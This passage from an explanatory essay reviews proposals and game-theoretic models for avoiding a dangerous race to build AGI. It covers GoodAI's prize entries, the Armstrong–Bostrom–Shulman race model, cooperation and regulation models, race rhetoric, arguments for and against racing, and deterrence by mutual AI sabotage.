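Denkenberger and Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on existential risk, won another top prize for a classification of "global solutions", which would make every AI on Earth safe, not only one developer's. They later published what appears to be an expanded version, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019), which sorted the solutions into four groups. People could prevent advanced AI altogether, use the first superintelligent AI to stop any others, let many AIs keep one another in check,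 or merge humans with AI.

They rejected prevention as unethical and ineffective. A UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would need the power to use force, and they thought only a spectacular accident could win support for that. They were also uneasy about using the first AI to take over the world, because even intending to do so might provoke a rival to attack. One of the options they preferred was selling AI safety as a service, as companies sell antivirus software. This is close to the Prague signatories' free helpline, except that the provider would have customers and a reason to keep them happy. They admitted that a customer could still give a well-controlled AI a selfish goal.

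The remaining $3,000 went to Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelance developer of brain-inspired AGI, for an entry on mitigating the problems of the race. Klimek, a business consultant, won $2,000 for a framework to manage the risks as AI and AGI emerge. Morris Stuttard, who writes screenplays and video games, and Anastasia Slabukho won the same amount for proposing an "AI Engineers' Guild".

The last of the runners-up, Gordon Worley (2018), proposed a compromise between regulation and goodwill in *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation*. His self-regulatory organisation for AGI would change developers' incentives to favour safety over capabilities. It could attract members by letting them share patents or trade secrets, and could shut outsiders out of the market, as many professional groups do. A government that later decided to regulate would have an organisation ready to do the work. This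 answers the Tokyo signatories' fear of clumsy rules quite well, because people who understand the technology would write them. But if one developer doesn't join, the organisation may have no way to stop it, and members may fall behind by being careful.

### The panel in Prague

Five of the prize winners came to the Human-Level AI conference in August 2018 for a panel called "AI Race and Societal Impacts". GoodAI brought them together with Yampolskiy, Dignum, Ó hÉigeartaigh and people from the UN's crime and justice research institute, the American military research agency DARPA and the chipmaker NVIDIA, among others. The Tokyo signatories had asked for this kind of mixed group.

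Worley spoke on the panel, but he seems to have learned more from talking to researchers at the rest of the conference. Many of them thought AGI needed only the normal caution of any engineering project. One asked him whether to publish an idea that might move AI in a dangerous direction or keep it secret, and Worley realised that researchers had no standard procedure for this. He wanted a trusted organisation to receive such ideas. He also kept most of his conference notes private in case they helped somebody build AGI sooner.

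### What the prize achieved

The prize fell short of its main objective. The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution to all the pitfalls of a race. Duettmann and colleagues agreed that the effort gave no "complete solution", but called it a valuable contribution to understanding narrower issues, such as the AI weapons race. Their praise is not independent, since Afanasjeva and Yampolskiy both signed the paper. Nobody could have expected a $15,000 prize to solve a problem of this size, and the Tokyo signatories had said beforehand that they might end up with only a set of proposals.

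The prize did more for understanding, though it is hard to say how much of the work it prompted. Aldana thanked a Yale professor for introducing the subject in a seminar, so the paper may owe more to the seminar than to the competition. The paper's introduction also partly repeats GoodAI's own assumptions. Its discussion of the first mover's decisive advantage and exponential growth closely follows the Prague report, including the reference to Pandora's box.

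As for awareness, entries came from many countries and the winners included a novelist and a consultant, which suits the aim of gathering diverse ideas. But none of the winners' biographies mentions a job at a leading AI company, and those companies' decisions would matter most in a race.

The winning ideas led to a few academic publications, but there is no sign that a company or government adopted any of the proposals. Yampolskiy invited entrants to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, which published the article by Turchin and colleagues. The article later appeared in the book *Artificial Superintelligence*. Worley posted his proposal as a preprint that autumn.

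Duettmann and colleagues also described an alternative to large prizes, in which researchers who made small advances in safety could buy shares in the success of related work. Many people could then profit from partial progress, instead of one team claiming the whole reward. GoodAI stayed with competitions and said the next round would probably set more concrete measures and test whether solutions were robust. Its later results page lists only the first two rounds.

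## How do her views compare with other work on AI races from those years?

The title of the Prague report, *Avoiding the Precipice*, echoes *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose mathematical model the report cites first. Armstrong and his colleagues tried to work out how careful a team would be when racing others to build the first powerful AI. They thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later co-signed the Prague report, for discussions.

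### Why a leader cuts safety

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI succeeds. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everybody. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's success compared with its own. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

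Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses a safety level s, its rival can overtake it only by going just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the rival, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The highest safety level at which the rival gains nothing by overtaking is therefore where s − D = s(1 − e). This gives s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

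With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50 percent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

This is good support for Afanasjeva's case for sharing the benefits of AGI. An enmity of 0.4 means a rival's success is worth 60 percent as much to a team as its own, and a promise to share could make it worth that much. Armstrong and colleagues also suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, much as the Prague signatories did later. But teams choose their safety levels before anyone has won, so a promise helps only if the rival already believes it.

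The example also helps explain a puzzle in the Prague report, why sensible developers would endanger themselves. At an enmity of 0.4, both teams would much rather see the other succeed than have a disaster, and both know the exact risk. If both were completely safe, the leader could expect a payoff of 1 and its rival 0.6, but instead they can expect 0.5 and 0.3. Developers can therefore endanger themselves without malice or misjudgement. The model can't support the claim that the first AGI would win everything, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be very powerful.

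### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know different amounts. The table uses their formulas with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, so skill can count for up to twice as much as skimping on safety.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60.0% |
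| Only their own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The model's result on information is more surprising. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting them would win it the race. This counts against openness about capabilities, which Afanasjeva and her co-authors generally favoured as a source of trust. They seem to have known about the problem, since they cited this model when they warned that some intuitive forms of cooperation might make AI less safe, though they didn't say which forms.

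The result has exceptions too. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought teams effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Leading companies now know much more about what their systems can do, so in practice they can either keep that knowledge private or share it. Sharing can be safer when enmity is low and skill counts for little. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. This gives some support to Afanasjeva's approach of building trust before attempting anything sensitive. It also suggests that rivals who publish figures on their models' abilities, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, are taking a risk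 if they still badly want to beat each other.

Openness about safety research is different because a team can publish a better way to test its AI without revealing how close it is to finishing. Armstrong and colleagues didn't include safety research, but it is easy to add to their model. If shared methods halved the speed that a team loses by being careful, the leader in the first example could double its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. The Prague signatories' anonymous helpline does well by this standard because it would spread safety methods without revealing who was ahead.

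### Who enters, who cooperates and when rules help

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, asked who would enter a race at all, which Afanasjeva didn't address. They modelled the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays to compete and only the winner gets the prize. They expected few competitors, because weaker teams would stay out rather than spend money and lose. They also found that an intermediate prize, for something short of AGI, would raise investment and the quality of research, but would also make AGI more likely and public control more urgent. GoodAI's first prize round, which rewarded steps towards general AI, could have had similar effects, though such a small prize is unlikely to have changed anyone's plans. The finding also complicates the idea that coming second should be acceptable, because a better reward for second place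 may attract more effort to the race. Naudé and Dimitri recommended that governments tax AI and buy it through public procurement, so that winning would be worth less. However, the teams in their model choose only how much to invest, whereas Afanasjeva was concerned with what teams would skip to save time and whether they could trust each other.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, came closest to supplying the theory that her trust proposals lacked. The three, who then worked at OpenAI, listed five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

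- They trust each other to cooperate.
- They gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- They lose little if they cooperate and others don't.
- They gain little by exploiting others' cooperation.
- They lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Low-stakes cooperation helps mainly by reducing what a company risks losing if it cooperates alone. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to a company, exploiting a cooperative rival 2, mutual defection 1 and cooperating alone 0. The company should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If cooperating alone is worth 0.5 instead, a probability above 33 percent is enough. Askell and colleagues also recommended increasing openness gradually, which limits what anyone can gain by cheating at any one step. They were less worried about rules than the Tokyo signatories, and thought regulation, liability and market forces were the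 most likely reason that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. They also cited OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This was a very clear example of the willingness to accept second place that Afanasjeva wanted. But they wrote mostly about private companies, and gave much less attention than she did to armies, states and whose values an AGI would spread.

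On regulation, the most useful comparison is with *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In its model, careless teams work faster than careful ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and teams tend to imitate whoever is doing well. In one case, carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, so the final prize matters most. If the risk of a setback is above 78 percent, teams become careful without regulation. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would be better off if everyone were careful, but carelessness spreads, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, regulation does harm by slowing useful innovation. This is more precise than the Tokyo signatories' comparison with Prohibition, but it depends on what a setback means. A 30 percent risk may be tolerable if teams lose their winnings, but hardly if humanity loses control of its future. Han and colleagues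 also included teams that start carefully and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, adding these teams did not change the conditions under which safety prevailed, a discouraging result for gradual trust-building. They did better in long races, where each round's earnings matter more than the final prize. Afanasjeva's proposals therefore have a better chance if AGI is still far off, or if it arrives in many profitable steps. Her texts also discuss how a winner might share its gains, which Han and colleagues left out.

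### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of an actual AI race and of describing AI development as one. Their concerns included cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. They dated the paper November 2017, the same autumn as the Prague report, which referred to a race and a winner.

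Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning applies to some extent to GoodAI's contest, "Solving the AI Race". The title implies that a race exists, although Rosa and colleagues had thought a widely recognised race to AGI was probably still years away. But the warning was about the rhetoric of a race for strategic advantage, which urges people to win. GoodAI asked people to make the race less dangerous, and entrants could hardly have done that without discussing a race.

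The Prague report's claim that the first mover's advantage "will be decisive" seems more troublesome than its title. Anyone who believes the claim has a reason to hurry, even though the signatories may have wanted the opposite. The journal version of *To Regulate or Not*, by Han and colleagues, pointed out that belief in a race can make it real through its consequences, even if there was no race to begin with. Afanasjeva and her co-authors worried about the media frightening people with stories about AI, but they don't seem to have been as careful in describing the advantage of being first.

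Race rhetoric has since become much louder. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how American technology companies promote a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In June 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge presented a collection of essays against treating AI as a zero-sum competition. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors thought the accuracy of this description mattered less than its potential to become self-fulfilling.

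### The case for racing

In Afanasjeva's texts almost nobody defends racing. By 2025 it had influential defenders, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out their case before arguing against it. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. In their view, a democracy that holds back risks its own survival if an authoritarian state might win. They can add that AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They can also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research, because researchers learn most from advanced systems and may soon need those systems to do some of the research.

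There is another possible argument for speed. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when rivals can't be sure what the others have. If the ambiguous period is worse, there may be a reason to get through it quickly.

The case for racing starts from a premise very close to the Prague report's, that the first mover would have a decisive lead. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted this. An AGI might easily defeat AI from several generations earlier but fail to defeat a system only slightly behind it. A leader would also struggle to stay far ahead, because rivals could steal its models, train their own on its outputs or sabotage its data centers. They thought an intelligence explosion might not help the leader either,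 since the faster AI improved, the more likely the leader would be to lose control of it.

They also thought racing was more dangerous than its supporters acknowledge. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Solving alignment, so that AI systems act as their developers intend, would still leave the dangers of misuse, preventive war, and people gradually handing power to machines. The effect of these arguments is easiest to see in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative payoffs.

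| What happens | Payoff to a state, on the case for racing | Payoff after their objections |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival doesn't | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Its rival races and it doesn't | 0 | 0 |

If the case for racing is right, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the objections hold, a state does equally well by racing or holding back when its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing when its rival races. With these payoffs, a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need to claim that cooperation brings extra benefits and that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Any extra benefit from cooperation would turn the game into a Stag Hunt, where trust-building helps most.

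The claim about restraint seems plausible but is hard to test. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that a race to AGI had not yet started, since governments were investing relatively little and talent still moved between leading labs and countries. They also cited Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither China's public statements nor the evidence on its investment showed that it was pursuing such a race. If they were right, a state that started racing for fear of a rival could prompt that rival to race too.

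### Deterrence without trust

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a different answer in 2025, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each state would threaten to disable any rival's project that came close to superintelligence, using covert sabotage or cyberattacks, or military strikes as a last resort. No state would then gain by rushing ahead, because the others would stop it. Duettmann and colleagues had treated an adversary's wish to stop the leader as a danger of the race, but Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to use it to prevent a race.

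Deterrence doesn't require goodwill, and unlike Afanasjeva's proposals, it can restrain a developer who refuses to join any alliance. It could also buy time for safety research and negotiation. But states would have to believe that their rivals were willing to attack, and mistakes could be catastrophic. If companies made their data centers secure enough to resist sabotage, missiles might be the only threat left. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without large data centers, which are easy targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought the idea deserved more study but couldn't say whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

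They preferred international cooperation, and some of their suggestions, such as joint work on safety techniques, would have fit in the Prague report. They added verification, so that each side could check that the other was keeping an agreement, and enforcement, so that a side that broke it would lose more than it gained. They admitted that there were few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggested severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They didn't try to estimate how likely states were to agree to any of this.
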